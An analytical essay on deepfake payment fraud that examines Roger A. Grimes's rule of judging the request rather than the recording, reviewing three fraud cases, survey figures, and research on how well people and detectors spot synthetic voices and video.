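# Roger A. Grimes on deepfake fraud and the warning signs in a request

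## Deepfake payment fraud and Grimes's account of the threat

In deepfake payment fraud, a criminal uses a deepfake to impersonate a senior colleague on a call or in a video meeting and gets an employee who can make payments to send company money. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Roger A. Grimes, a security author and an adviser at the training company KnowBe4, writes and lectures about this kind of fraud. He advises employees to judge the request rather than the audio or video.

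Criminals committed this kind of payment fraud before deepfakes existed, and it doesn't require AI. Social engineering means tricking a person into an action that harms them or their employer, and it is called vishing when it happens by telephone or voice message. Business email compromise is payment fraud by email from a hijacked or imitated business account. In one form, CEO fraud, the criminal poses as a senior executive to get an employee to send money or data, often with a phone call to back up the email. Fox News' *Israel says con men stole millions from global companies* describes a case in which the suspects allegedly just phoned companies in Europe, claimed to be senior executives and told staff to transfer large sums. Estimates at the time put the cost of such scams at $1.8 billion over two years.

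A deepfake adds a familiar voice or face, so an employee can no longer spot the fraud by noticing that the caller sounds nothing like the boss.

### How an attack runs

The criminals first choose a target, usually someone in finance or accounting who can move money and is unlikely to argue with the chief executive. They then research that person using public sources. In *AI Attacks Are Coming in a Big Way Now!*, Grimes (2025) writes that this research can reveal names, positions, phone numbers, hobbies and the projects an employee is working on. He expects AI agents to take over this research and do it better than people.

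Fraudsters also need material to copy, and executives provide plenty by giving interviews and speaking at conferences. In 2024, according to SecurityWeek, criminals used a cloned voice, a fake WhatsApp account and YouTube footage to imitate the head of the advertising group WPP, but the attempt failed. Cloning also requires less audio than it once did. Early tools needed a few minutes of speech, while Grimes (2025), in *The Rapid Advancement of Malicious AI Is Changing Cyberdefense Forevermore*, reports cloning real voices from clips as short as six seconds.

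The criminals next supply a pretext to explain the request. They favour a confidential deal, because secrecy explains why the employee has never heard of it and gives them a reason not to ask anyone. The criminals often send the story by email or text message, then use the call to settle any doubts it raised. The employee then pays, sometimes in several instalments, and the criminals move the money on through other accounts before anyone at the company discusses the payment with colleagues.

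### Three cases

The earliest well-known case dates from March 2019. The head of a British energy firm took a call from a man he believed to be the chief executive of the firm's German parent company. The caller asked him to send €220,000 (about US$243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. The British executive recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, and he paid. The caller rang again to say the parent company had reimbursed the money, then a third time to ask for a second payment. The executive refused, because the reimbursement had not arrived and this call came from an Austrian number. The first payment had already left Hungary for Mexico and other places.

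No one has firmly established that AI was involved. The story became public when Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud specialist at the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, described it to *The Wall Street Journal* without naming the firm. Kirsch believed that the thieves had used commercial voice software, and when he tried such software on his own voice, the copy sounded real. His test shows that convincing voice cloning was possible in 2019, but the public record contains no recording or forensic analysis of the calls, and a good human mimic would also fit the facts.

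The Hong Kong case of 2024 is better documented. That January, a finance employee at the local office of a multinational received an email about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but was reassured by a video meeting with the chief financial officer and several other people the employee recognised, all of whom were fake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and discovered the fraud about a week later on checking with head office. Hong Kong police described the case to reporters in February. In May the engineering firm Arup confirmed that it was the victim and that the criminals had used fake voices and images.

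Police thought the criminals had prepared the video beforehand from public footage. The figures on screen asked the employee for a self-introduction and gave orders before the meeting ended abruptly, and further instructions followed by message. In Grimes's version, the employee asked a question that the criminals had no clip to answer, so they cut the call and blamed the boss's internet connection. Newspaper reports of the police briefing mention the abrupt ending but not the question. In both accounts, the fake colleagues of early 2024 could not hold a conversation. Grimes later became alarmed largely because newer ones can.

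The third case is the largest, and so far it consists of allegations. On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. Police had arrested them in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and extradition requests are pending (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). No court has convicted any of them on these charges, and Sheetrit's lawyers deny them (Heaton, *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, 2026).

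Prosecutors allege that the scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and took more than $129 million. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) describes a two-stage method. Someone posing as the chief executive asked an employee for help with a confidential transaction, using AI to mimic the executive's voice or image on calls. The employee was then sent to a second impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a large international firm and told the employee to pay. The group targeted thousands of companies, often their accounting departments, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press story. Soall allegedly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". The script included language for persuading employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues, according to Bot Mutiny's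 *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026).

In October 2024 an employee of a New York investment firm received a message, apparently from the chief executive, about joining a deal that required a nondisclosure agreement. The message directed the employee to a lawyer. The employee authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it, according to Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*. Among the other targets, a financial technology company in the United Kingdom allegedly lost $11.6 million, a Florida pet food company $5.2 million and a Missouri hospital system $4.8 million. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, reports that the money went to accounts in the United States, Europe, the United Arab Emirates, China and elsewhere, and then into cryptocurrency.

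Prosecutors have not made public how much of the $129 million depended on a synthetic voice, so the whole sum can't be attributed to deepfakes. Bot Mutiny points out that their announcement, which uses the odd term "super intelligence", names no tools and does not explain how the imitation worked. The six losses it itemises come to $31.9 million, about a quarter of the total. Much of the alleged method, including emails, messages through the signature service DocuSign and a script on paper, predates voice cloning. An employee who has never spoken to a particular lawyer also has no voice to compare, so cloning that lawyer's voice would add little.

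### Grimes and his change of mind

Grimes came to AI late in his career. By his own count he has worked in computer security for 38 years, eleven of them at Microsoft. He wrote a weekly security column for the magazines *InfoWorld* and *CSO* from 2005 to 2019, according to the World Economic Forum's *Roger A. Grimes*. He has been at KnowBe4 for nearly eight years, and his title there is CISO (chief information security officer) Advisor. KnowBe4 earns money when companies worry about social engineering. Grimes has argued for more than twenty years that social engineering is the leading cause of successful break-ins, and he puts its share at 70 to 90 percent.

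He has also written sixteen books, by his own count. *Cryptography Apocalypse* (2019) is about the day when quantum computers break today's encryption. Grimes (2026) describes the latest book in *New Book! How AI and Quantum Impact Cyber Threats and Defenses*. Roughly half of it covers AI and half covers quantum computing, with attacks before defences in each half. Rothke, a security manager who has known Grimes for years, praises the book's restraint about quantum computing in a friendly review, *Ben's Book of the Month*.

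Grimes also used to be restrained about AI. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he described AI attacks in every talk he gave, but ended by telling audiences they were unlikely to fall victim to one because the old methods were "working just fine". He recalls that people laughed and sighed with relief.

By July 2025 he had dropped the line. In a post that month, he wrote that anyone successfully attacked that year had probably encountered AI in the attack. In an August post, *If You Think Social Engineering Is Bad, It's Going To Get Worse*, Grimes (2025) dated the change to "a few weeks ago". In February 2026, he placed it between March and July 2025, when deepfakes, AI-written messages and automated hacking tools all matured enough to convince him.

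The November 2025 post gives his reasons in most detail, tracing how the technology developed. In early 2024 a criminal could produce a convincing video of anyone, but had to record it in advance. In early 2025 Grimes and his colleagues saw a Chinese website that let users put on another person's face live, though they still spoke in their own voice. Tools that also changed the voice came soon after, first as online services and then as software for a powerful laptop. The last step was to have a chatbot speak in place of the criminal. Perry Carpenter, a colleague at KnowBe4, showed one at the company's conference in April 2025. He gave it a persona and a goal, and it generated its own replies to get information from its victim. Grimes adds that AI had by then begun to beat people in social engineering contests, and he cites a result in which AI was 24.8% more likely than a human to get personal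 information out of someone.

Grimes bases his forecast on a rule of thumb that a malicious use demonstrated by researchers takes six to twelve months to reach the kits that ordinary criminals buy. In *AI and Quantum Computing Impacts on Cybersecurity*, a webinar that KnowBe4 posted in April, Grimes (2026) predicts that by the end of 2026 "most social engineering will be AI enabled", along with most hacking in general. He had written the previous November that if he was off on timing, it would not be by much.

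The capability half of this argument seems solid, and the lag is plausible. But knowing when criminals can get a tool doesn't tell us how many will use it. His old closing line was about adoption. Criminals had little reason to change what worked, and many still have little reason to put a live fake of the finance director on screen if a decent email will do.

### Whether the figures can test the forecast

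A proper test would need a fair sample of all social engineering attempts and a reliable way to tell which ones involved AI, and no published figure is based on both.

The FBI's figures appear at first to count heavily against Grimes's account. The report for 2025 from its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) was the first to include a section on AI, which recorded 22,364 complaints and losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Those complaints were about 2% of the 1,008,597 total given in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. AI-linked losses from business email compromise were $30.3 million, about 1% of the $3 billion IC3 reports for the whole category.

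PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025* explains that FBI analysts applied the AI label only where the person complaining had mentioned AI. Someone who falls for a cloned voice may never find out that it was cloned. The New York indictment gives a rough idea of how much could be missing. Spread evenly over its twenty months, the alleged $129 million comes to about $77 million for 2025, from one group, which is more than twice the FBI's figure for all AI-linked business email compromise that year. The comparison is loose, because some of the victims were outside the United States and may never have complained to the FBI. The FBI figure is best treated as a minimum, and it stops a year short of Grimes's deadline.

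Surveys by the research company Gartner have the opposite problem, because they make deepfakes seem to be everywhere. Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025 and found that 62% of their organisations had experienced a deepfake attack in the previous twelve months. Grimes (2025), in *Unmasking the Deepfake Threat*, quotes this figure as evidence of a significant threat. But it covers two different kinds of attack, fake calls to employees and attempts to fool automated face or voice checks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Deepfake Attacks Hit Two-Thirds of Businesses*. Gartner's *Why CIOs Can't Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) gives lower figures for calls alone, 43% for audio and 37% for video.

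Gartner's next survey came out in September 2026, well into the year Grimes had singled out. Kobie (2026), in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*, gives 41% for phone calls and 36% for video calls. Ucar, in *Deepfake Statistics 2026*, puts the sample at 297 and the video figure at 35%. The figures had barely changed since the previous survey. A two-point difference is well within chance for samples of around 300, and the two surveys may not have asked quite the same people the same question, but they show no sign of deepfake calls spreading to many more companies.

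That still doesn't refute the forecast. Gartner counts organisations that noticed at least one incident, so a company that had a single odd phone call counts the same as one that gets them every week, and attacks could multiply tenfold without the percentage changing much. The survey also can't be used to work out what share of all attacks use AI. In the 2026 results, 79% of security chiefs had seen phishing or business email compromise by email, nearly twice the proportion who had seen a deepfake phone call, but the results don't show how many of those emails were written by a chatbot, and it could be most of them.

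KnowBe4's own figure comes closest to what Grimes predicted. Its 2026 report classed 86% of phishing attacks as AI-driven, according to Security MEA's *Knowbe4 Reports 86% of Phishing Attacks are Now AI-Driven*. Taken at face value, this matches his forecast, at least for phishing. But his July 2025 post had already cited a figure of 82.6% for phishing emails, from a KnowBe4 subsidiary. If AI-enabled social engineering includes messages written with a chatbot's help, then by KnowBe4's numbers the forecast was already true of phishing emails when he made it. Neither percentage measures the use of fake voices and faces, if that is what he meant.

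## Grimes's rule: judge the request, not the recording

Grimes's advice doesn't depend on his forecast. He had published the core of it by August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. It then dealt with ordinary phishing, messages that trick people into clicking, paying or giving up a password. He changed very little when he later extended it to deepfakes.

### How the rule developed

In *Teach Two Things to Decrease Phishing Attack Success*, Grimes (2022) wanted a lesson short enough to teach anyone. He describes two traits of a risky email, text or phone call: the recipient wasn't expecting it, and the sender wants something the recipient has never done for them before. When both are present, the recipient should slow down and make an out-of-band check before acting. This means confirming the request through a separate channel that the recipient already trusts and opens themselves,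 for example by calling the person on a number known to be good.

Grimes deliberately left out the commonly taught question of whether you recognise the sender. Criminals can fake a friend's address or take over the friend's account. Leaving it out made the rule easy to extend to deepfakes, because a cloned voice is another way for a stranger to seem familiar, and Grimes already gave familiarity little weight.

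The list then grew before it shrank again. In December 2023, Grimes (2023), in *Security Awareness Training Can Help Defeat Deepfake and AI Phishing*, gave seven warning signs:

- an unexpected and unusual request
- a strange sending address
- arrival at an odd time, such as at night or on a weekend
- strong urgency, with a threat of harm for delay
- a link that doesn't lead to the real brand's website
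- an uncomfortable gut feeling about the request
- an unexpected and possibly dangerous attachment

The address, the link and the attachment apply only to written messages, so an employee on a phone call can check for at most four of the seven warning signs. Grimes's central argument, made in the same post, is that "the scammer has to communicate the scam". However good the imitation is, the criminals get nothing until the victim does something for them, so at some point they have to ask for it.

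Grimes's rule is to look for request red flags, which are warning signs in what someone asks for and how, such as surprise, novelty, urgency or secrecy. The alternative is to look for media artefacts, which are flaws in the sound or picture that may show a recording or call is synthetic. Criminals can remove artefacts by using better software, but they still have to make the request.

By April 2024 Grimes had returned to two traits. In *The Art of Huh?*, Grimes (2024) calls the feeling they produce a "Huh?" moment and tells readers to treat it as a signal to stop and research. He recalls having such a moment each time he failed a simulated phishing test, and dismissing it too quickly. If his experience is typical, people often notice that a request is odd but don't stop to check it.

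He applied the rule to deepfakes at length that November. In *Step-by-Step To Creating Your First Realistic Deepfake Video in a Few Minutes*, Grimes (2024) tells readers to worry less about whether something is AI and more about whether it is "BS". He also says that if he had one minute to teach people how to spot scams, he would spend it on the two traits. He gives the same two traits, and the same instruction to check by another trusted method, in the webinar that KnowBe4 posted in April 2026. The talk is probably older, because he refers to 2026 as a year still to come, and KnowBe4's *AI & Quantum Attacks Exposed* (2025) advertises a live session by Grimes on the same subjects for 10 December 2025.

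### His reasons

Grimes argues first that fakes are now cheap to make and too good for ordinary people to catch. When he tried the tools in 2024, setting up the free accounts took longer than making a video, and he thought a first attempt would fool most people. By December 2025 he had put the share of people who would be fooled at 99%, without citing a test. His argument would hold at a much lower share, because the group in the New York indictment allegedly targeted thousands of companies, and at that scale a fake that convinces one employee in fifty is good enough.

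Grimes is more persuasive when he tells a story about his own advice going wrong. In *Brad Pitt Romance Scams Pushed By AI-Enabled Deepfakes*, Grimes (2025) recalls helping people who had fallen for a supposed celebrity online. He told them to ask for a photo that would be easy for the real person to take and hard for anyone else to produce, such as the musician Yanni poking a finger into the roof of his car. At first the scammers refused or disappeared. Then they got good at Photoshop and sent the photo, and the victims took it as proof that Grimes was wrong. Some hated him for having suggested it. He gives no count of cases, but the anecdote shows a danger in testing the media. Once criminals can pass the test, it gives the victim what looks like evidence that the fake is genuine.

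He also distrusts deepfake detectors, software that estimates whether audio, video or an image is synthetic. In November 2024 he reported that a KnowBe4 colleague, James McQuiggan, had tried several and found that they missed too many fakes and raised too many false alarms. Grimes concluded then that detectors can help but nobody should rely on them. In the later webinar he says, "They don't work," but offers no new test results to explain the stronger claim.

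Perry Carpenter, the KnowBe4 colleague who demonstrated the talking chatbot, has a different objection, which Grimes repeats in both posts. Carpenter argues that nearly every camera, microphone and meeting tool will soon use AI to improve what it records. A detector that looks for AI will then find it almost everywhere, including in legitimate calls, so even its correct results won't help identify fraud. That seems right about tools that only detect whether AI altered a recording. The objection is weaker against tools that check whether the voice belongs to the finance director, since removing background noise doesn't turn one person's voice into another's.

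The two traits also cover frauds with no synthetic media, which I suspect is the most practical reason to prefer them. An employee can't know in advance whether the voice on the phone comes from software, a human mimic or a stranger. Nobody has settled that question for the British energy firm, even after the fraud. Someone following Grimes's rule would ring the German head office in any of those cases.

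Even if scammers must communicate the scam, their request may not look odd. Suppose criminals take over a supplier's email account and send the usual monthly invoice on the usual day, with a new bank account number. The customer was expecting an invoice and has paid this supplier many times, so on a plain reading neither trait is present. Grimes concedes that the rule won't catch every scam and says it catches most, but he gives no figures. He also predicts that AI agents will research targets better than people do, which could make this problem worse, because a criminal who knows what an employee is working on can ask for something the employee half expects.

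Grimes has not entirely given up on artefacts. The December 2025 post with the 99% figure promotes a KnowBe4 product that lets companies make deepfakes of their own executives for training, and he writes that trainees will learn "practical cues" for recognising manipulated media. SecureWorld advertised a phishing webinar in which he would show how to spot "subtle clues" of machine-written emails. Infosec Conferences' *Cyber CSI 2.0* (2026) dates the webinar to 11 February 2026. The webinar is fairly easy to reconcile with his rule, because a specialist examining a suspicious email afterwards has time to look for such clues. The training cues are harder to reconcile with it if he believes that the fakes fool 99% of people.

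### Urgency, secrecy and odd ways to pay

Other writers on fraud usually give longer lists of red flags, most of which Grimes also names somewhere. In 2022 he said that a "stressor event" should add to suspicion. He used the term for a threat of losing money, an account or a deal that pushes the victim to decide fast. Urgency is also among the seven signs of 2023.

Secrecy also features in frauds without deepfakes. Grimes (2025), in *A New Real Cash Scam Sweeps Across the U.S.*, describes callers who pose as federal agents and persuade people to withdraw their savings in cash. They tell victims to lie to the bank and keep the matter from their spouses. Grimes (2022), in *Beware of New Holiday Gift Card Scams*, warns about demands to settle a bill with gift cards, and Grimes (2026), in *Love in the Age of AI*, adds cryptocurrency to the payment methods that should raise suspicion. In the 2026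 post, which is about romance scams, he sums up his position as "stop evaluating the person and start scrutinizing the transaction".

The payment sign is less useful for companies. Grimes writes that professional romance scammers avoid traditional wire transfers because banks may stop them. In Hong Kong, in the British case and in the New York indictment, the criminals wanted bank transfers, which is how companies normally pay, so a finance employee watching for gift cards would have noticed nothing. The bank Wells Fargo has a more useful list for business payments in *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)*: high urgency, requests for confidentiality, and changes to payment details. An employee who checks for changed payment details would catch the altered invoice that the two traits miss.

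Grimes has decided against adding signs to the rule. In *If You Have Not Realized It, Vishing Is Really Taking Off*, Grimes (2025) calls his version a "two-point check" and says other people like to add to it. He thinks the additions make the check harder to teach and may let some scams through.

The March issue of OUCH (2025), the newsletter of the training organisation SANS, gives a looser version of the same idea. Mehta tells readers to focus on context instead of hunting for technical mistakes, such as whether a request is urgent or unexpected, or whether the person is behaving strangely. Mehta advises anyone with doubts to contact the person another way, and also recommends agreeing on a code word in advance, which Grimes's two-point check doesn't include.

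The two differ mainly over when to check. Under Mehta's advice, readers check when something feels wrong, while Grimes wants a check whenever both traits are present, even if the call feels normal. Mehta's opening story supports Grimes. An employee, Steve, gets a frantic video call from his manager, who wants a confidential report sent to a new email address. He recognises her face and voice and sends it without hesitating. Steve might have stopped if he had learned to treat urgency as a warning, but he had no doubts. Under Grimes's rule, the unexpected call and the new address would have been enough to require a check.

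### The rule in the three cases

The Hong Kong employee passed the first half of the test by noticing the red flag, and needed only to check the request. Biometric Update's *Deepfake videos looked so real that an employee agreed to send them* reports that the phrase "secret transactions" made the employee suspect that the email was phishing. Published accounts don't report whether the chief financial officer had ever asked for such a payment before, but the employee's reaction suggests not.

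The criminals set up the meeting that came next. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had invited the employee to it, as PC Gamer's *Financial worker attends company meeting with AI deepfakes of senior 'colleagues'* reports. The meeting looked much like a check, because the reassurance came through a different medium and from several familiar people. Someone who had learned only to confirm a request "using some other method", as Grimes words it in two of his deepfake posts, could believe they had done so.

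Switching to another medium isn't enough to verify a request, and neither is having more people vouch for it. If criminals control both the email and the meeting, the meeting is no evidence that the email is genuine. The employee has to choose the channel, using contact details that didn't come from the suspicious message or anyone it led to. Grimes's 2022 wording, with its example of a known good phone number, is much clearer on this than his later shorthand. Wells Fargo also warns against using a phone number or email address included in the message.

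The employee eventually made the right sort of check by asking head office, but only after all 15 transfers had gone through. The same call before the first transfer would probably have saved all the money, and a call between transfers would have saved some of it.

The British case is less clear-cut. The chief executive's call seems to have been unexpected, but the public accounts don't establish whether he had ordered payments from his British subsidiary before. If he had, paying on his instructions was not new, though the supplier may have been. Grimes says an action counts as new if the recipient has done it before but never for this requester. He doesn't say what to do when a familiar requester wants a familiar kind of payment sent to an unfamiliar account. Finance staff would do better to treat any payment to a new payee or account as a first-time request, because criminals most need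 to change where the money goes.

The executive ended the fraud by checking on the supposed reimbursement himself. He didn't have to decide whether the voice was genuine, because the caller couldn't alter what was in the firm's account. Ringing his boss on the usual number before the first payment would have been the same kind of check, made an hour or so earlier.

The New York indictment describes a more elaborate version of the Hong Kong scam. The employee knows of the supposed lawyer only through the first impostor, so hearing from the lawyer isn't independent confirmation, though it may feel like it because the lawyer seems to be a respectable outsider. To check properly, the employee would have to call the chief executive on the number in the company directory, or the law firm on a switchboard number found independently.

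Secrecy is especially useful to criminals in this scheme because asking a colleague is often the quickest out-of-band check. A confidential deal also gives an innocent explanation for why the request is unexpected and new, since a takeover is supposed to be a surprise and few employees have paid for one before. Shkvarun (2025), in *Scammers Can Deepfake Your CEO in Just 3 Minutes for $15*, mentions an acquisition as the reported pretext in a 2024 attempt to impersonate Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Under Grimes's rule, the employee still has to check, however good the explanation, because the request still has both traits.

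### Why the rule is to check and not to refuse

Honest requests can have both traits too. Grimes writes that nearly everything his boss asks for by email is unexpected, and that some of it is a first-time request. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 payment requests is fraudulent, and that both traits appear in 90% of fraudulent requests and 1% of honest ones. A million requests would then divide up like this:

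| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both traits present | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| One trait or neither | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged requests are frauds, or about 0.9%. The two traits appear 90 times as often in frauds as in honest requests, which makes them a strong signal, but fraud is so rare that a flagged request is still almost certainly honest. An employee who refused every flagged request would turn away 111 genuine ones for each fraud stopped. An employee who checks them all makes about 112 checks per fraud caught. At five minutes each, those checks take a little over nine hours of phone calls, a very small burden compared with losses like those in the three cases. The other ten frauds get through, however carefully staff follow the rule.

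The result depends heavily on how often honest requests have both traits. If the share is 10% instead of 1%, which is possible in an office where the boss is always asking for something new, catching each fraud takes about 1,112 checks and 93 hours. An employee who handles 50 requests a day would make five checks a day instead of one every two days.

The same numbers help assess Grimes's refusal to add more signs. Suppose a company tells staff to check only when a request is also urgent, and that urgency appears in 70% of the flagged frauds and 20% of the flagged honest requests. The number of checks per fraud caught falls to about 33, but staff catch 63 frauds per million requests instead of 90. Grimes is right that a longer list can let scams through if staff wait for every sign to appear. But if any extra sign is enough on its own to prompt a check, staff catch more frauds and make more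 calls. A company could add "any change of bank details" as a sign of this kind, and his only remaining objection would be that three signs are harder to teach than two.

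## The case for detecting the fake

Grimes's rule misses a fraud when the request looks ordinary. A person who notices that the caller's face looks wrong, or software that flags the call, could still stop it. Ahmed (2026), in *The growing problem of knowing what's real*, gives the examples of a voice note in which a manager seems to ask for a payment approval and a help desk call in which someone with a familiar voice asks for an account reset. Ahmed runs Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detectors, so he has an interest in the argument, but the gap he describes is real.

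Grimes's rule gives no warning, for example, when a job applicant uses a deepfake of someone else's face in a video interview. The rule requires a request to be both unexpected and new, but the interviewer expects the call, and the applicant is asking for a job, as every applicant does.

Some deepfakes make a claim but no request. Shortly before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news report showed Catherine Connolly, the eventual winner, withdrawing from the race. SANS gives the corporate example of a fake video in which a chief executive makes an announcement about the company. These cases fall outside payment fraud, but they show that judging the request can't be a general defence against deepfakes.

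### Artefact signs and live tests

The FBI's *Deepfake Media Scams*, a leaflet produced with the American Bankers Association Foundation, gives a typical list of media artefacts: blurred or distorted features, too much or too little blinking, unrealistic hair or teeth, sound out of sync with the picture, a flat voice, and odd shadows or lighting. The FBI apparently sees no need to choose between looking for artefacts and examining the request, since the leaflet also lists request red flags, such as urgency and unexpected requests for money or secrecy, and recommends verifying requests using trusted numbers.

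On a live call, an employee can also ask the caller to do something that the software will struggle to fake. In *Tips for Detecting Real-time Deepfakes*, Perry Carpenter (2025) suggests asking the caller to turn their head to the side, put a hand in front of their face or stick out their tongue. In *Can You Spot a Deepfake?*, Carpenter (2025) also suggests asking for a code word, which tests what the caller knows and works just as well on the phone.

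The visual tests exploit the way live face swapping works. The software finds the criminal's face in each webcam frame and draws the target's face over it, copying the criminal's pose and expression. It works best when the criminal looks straight at the camera. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) reports producing a realistic live fake at 35 frames per second, with negligible distortion as long as the face stayed frontal. When the head turns, the software has to draw parts of the face it may have little data on. When a hand passes in front, it has to separate hand pixels from face pixels, and older tools often drew the face over the fingers. *DF-Captcha* (2022) suggests that such weaknesses will last, because an attacker would need training data for many unrelated actions, while the defender can pick any one of them.

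The newest evidence on whether the tests still work is mixed. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) recorded 108 live sessions with six volunteers. Of these sessions, 36 were genuine and 72 used one of two publicly available face-swap tools, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. They ran a detector on each session and measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine session, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The detector's AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and 0.988 over a series of randomly chosen movements.

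The series helped, but the hand test didn't always. Against FaceFusion, covering part of the face lowered the AUC from 0.910 to 0.840. The researchers had switched on a feature that keeps hands and other objects in front of the swapped face, which may explain the drop, though they didn't test the tool without it. Against both tools, turning or leaning the head gave higher scores than holding still, but with six volunteers the gain could be due to chance. Smiling and similar expressions made no clear difference. All these scores come from software, so they don't measure what a finance employee would have noticed.

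Criminals can also avoid the tests. In a case Carpenter describes, staff at the security company Darktrace received voicemails in a clone of their chief executive's voice, so they had no live caller to test. Criminals can also keep the video short. Carpenter told Fowler (2026), in *Perry Carpenter KB4-CON 2026 Q&A*, that a criminal could keep up a plausible fake for 30 seconds, blame the hotel Wi-Fi and carry on by chat. The Hong Kong meeting went much the same way.

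### How well people spot fakes

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Overall accuracy was 55.5% (95% confidence interval 48.9% to 62.1%), so participants may have been guessing. Accuracy was 57.3% for video and 62.1% for audio, but the audio interval, 38% to 83%, is too wide to support a firm conclusion. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) covered only still pictures, in 36 studies with 13,197 participants. Accuracy was 56.1%, which is above chance but not by enough to protect a payment.

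Voices matter most for telephone fraud. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 speakers and recruited 604 listeners for two experiments. In one, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same" about 80% of the time. The median listener gave that answer only 11% of the time for two similar-sounding real people, so listeners weren't just answering "same" to every pair. In the other experiment, 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated, and correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

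The 80% result is more relevant to fraud, because the researchers didn't tell that group that any of the voices were synthetic, and an employee who answers the phone isn't expecting a clone either. But the listeners heard strangers in clips that averaged about five seconds, and in the second experiment people did better with longer clips. An employee who has worked with the boss for years and talks to the clone for ten minutes might notice more.

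People did better in some recent video experiments. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), viewers caught 282 of 390 deepfakes, or 72%, and wrongly called 82 of 390 real videos fake. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), viewers caught 71% of fakes in five-second videos, very rarely called real videos fake, and beat the automated detectors. People also beat the software on videos in *Is this real?*. The quality of the fakes varies a lot between experiments, which probably explains much of the disagreement in the results.

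Employees probably catch fewer fakes at work than these percentages suggest. Study participants know that their job is to find fakes, they often see as many fakes as real clips, and nobody is pressing them to pay a supplier within the hour. An employee on a call is thinking about the payment. Confidence isn't much help either, since the viewers who caught 72% of the fakes were as sure of their answers on fakes as on real videos, though less accurate on the fakes.

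Training people to detect deepfakes has had modest effects. In the studies that Diel and colleagues pooled, accuracy rose to about 65% with help such as feedback, AI support or exaggerated flaws. Stockner and colleagues found 62.2% accuracy in experiments that tried to improve detection. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that after brief training, listeners' brains responded differently to real and synthetic voices, but the listeners were no better at telling them apart.

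### How well software spots fakes

Detectors have often done extremely well on the collections of fakes that researchers use to build and compare them. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead tested them on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, on social media or on a free checking site. Three open-source audio detectors that had scored an AUC of 0.99 or 1.00 on their original test data scored between 0.43 and 0.58 on this material, about the same as guessing. Open-source video and image detectors also did much worse on it.

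Commercial products did better. The researchers tested 22 models from seven companies, and the best were right 78% of the time on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. None reached 90%, which the researchers took as the minimum accuracy of trained human analysts.

These figures may be too low because people tended to submit clips they couldn't judge themselves, which made the collection harder than average. But the best audio score is higher than it should be, because when the team couldn't trace an audio clip to its source, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. The commercial models date from December 2024. Newer ones may have improved, but so have the fakes, and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites further audits of commercial tools and public checking sites that found a similar gap between results in the laboratory and on real-world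 material.

In KnowBe4's webinar *Deepfake Detection & Defense Training for Organizations* (2026), Carpenter was more hopeful about detecting fakes in live video than in uploaded files. He said he had got fakes past every detection platform he had tried, sometimes without meaning to, and that some had flagged real recordings of him as fake. He put their accuracy on uploaded files at about a coin toss. On a live call, software can check the voice, the frame rate and signs of a living face together, and a criminal has to keep all of them convincing throughout.

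Laboratory results give him some support. The system in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) tracks where a caller looks and was right 82.5% of the time against two live deepfake methods. Firc and colleagues' full system, which combines random movements with automated detection, classified 94.4% of sessions correctly. It let through two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. Rejecting one genuine session in nine might be tolerable for opening a bank account, where the customer can try again, but it would soon become unworkable in a company's daily meetings.

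### Where Grimes overstates

Grimes's claim that detectors "don't work" fits open-source tools on real-world files fairly well. It doesn't fit the best commercial products, which perform well above chance, and it fits live detection least of all. The more cautious view he held in 2024 was closer to the evidence, and Carpenter still held much the same view in May 2026. Carpenter told Fowler that he wouldn't dismiss detectors, but would look for a workaround as soon as he knew how one worked.

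A detector can't show whether a real person is lying, which is a better argument for Grimes's distrust than any inaccuracy. If the supposed lawyer in the New York indictment spoke in their own voice, a perfect detector would classify the voice as human, and the employee might take this as a reason to pay.

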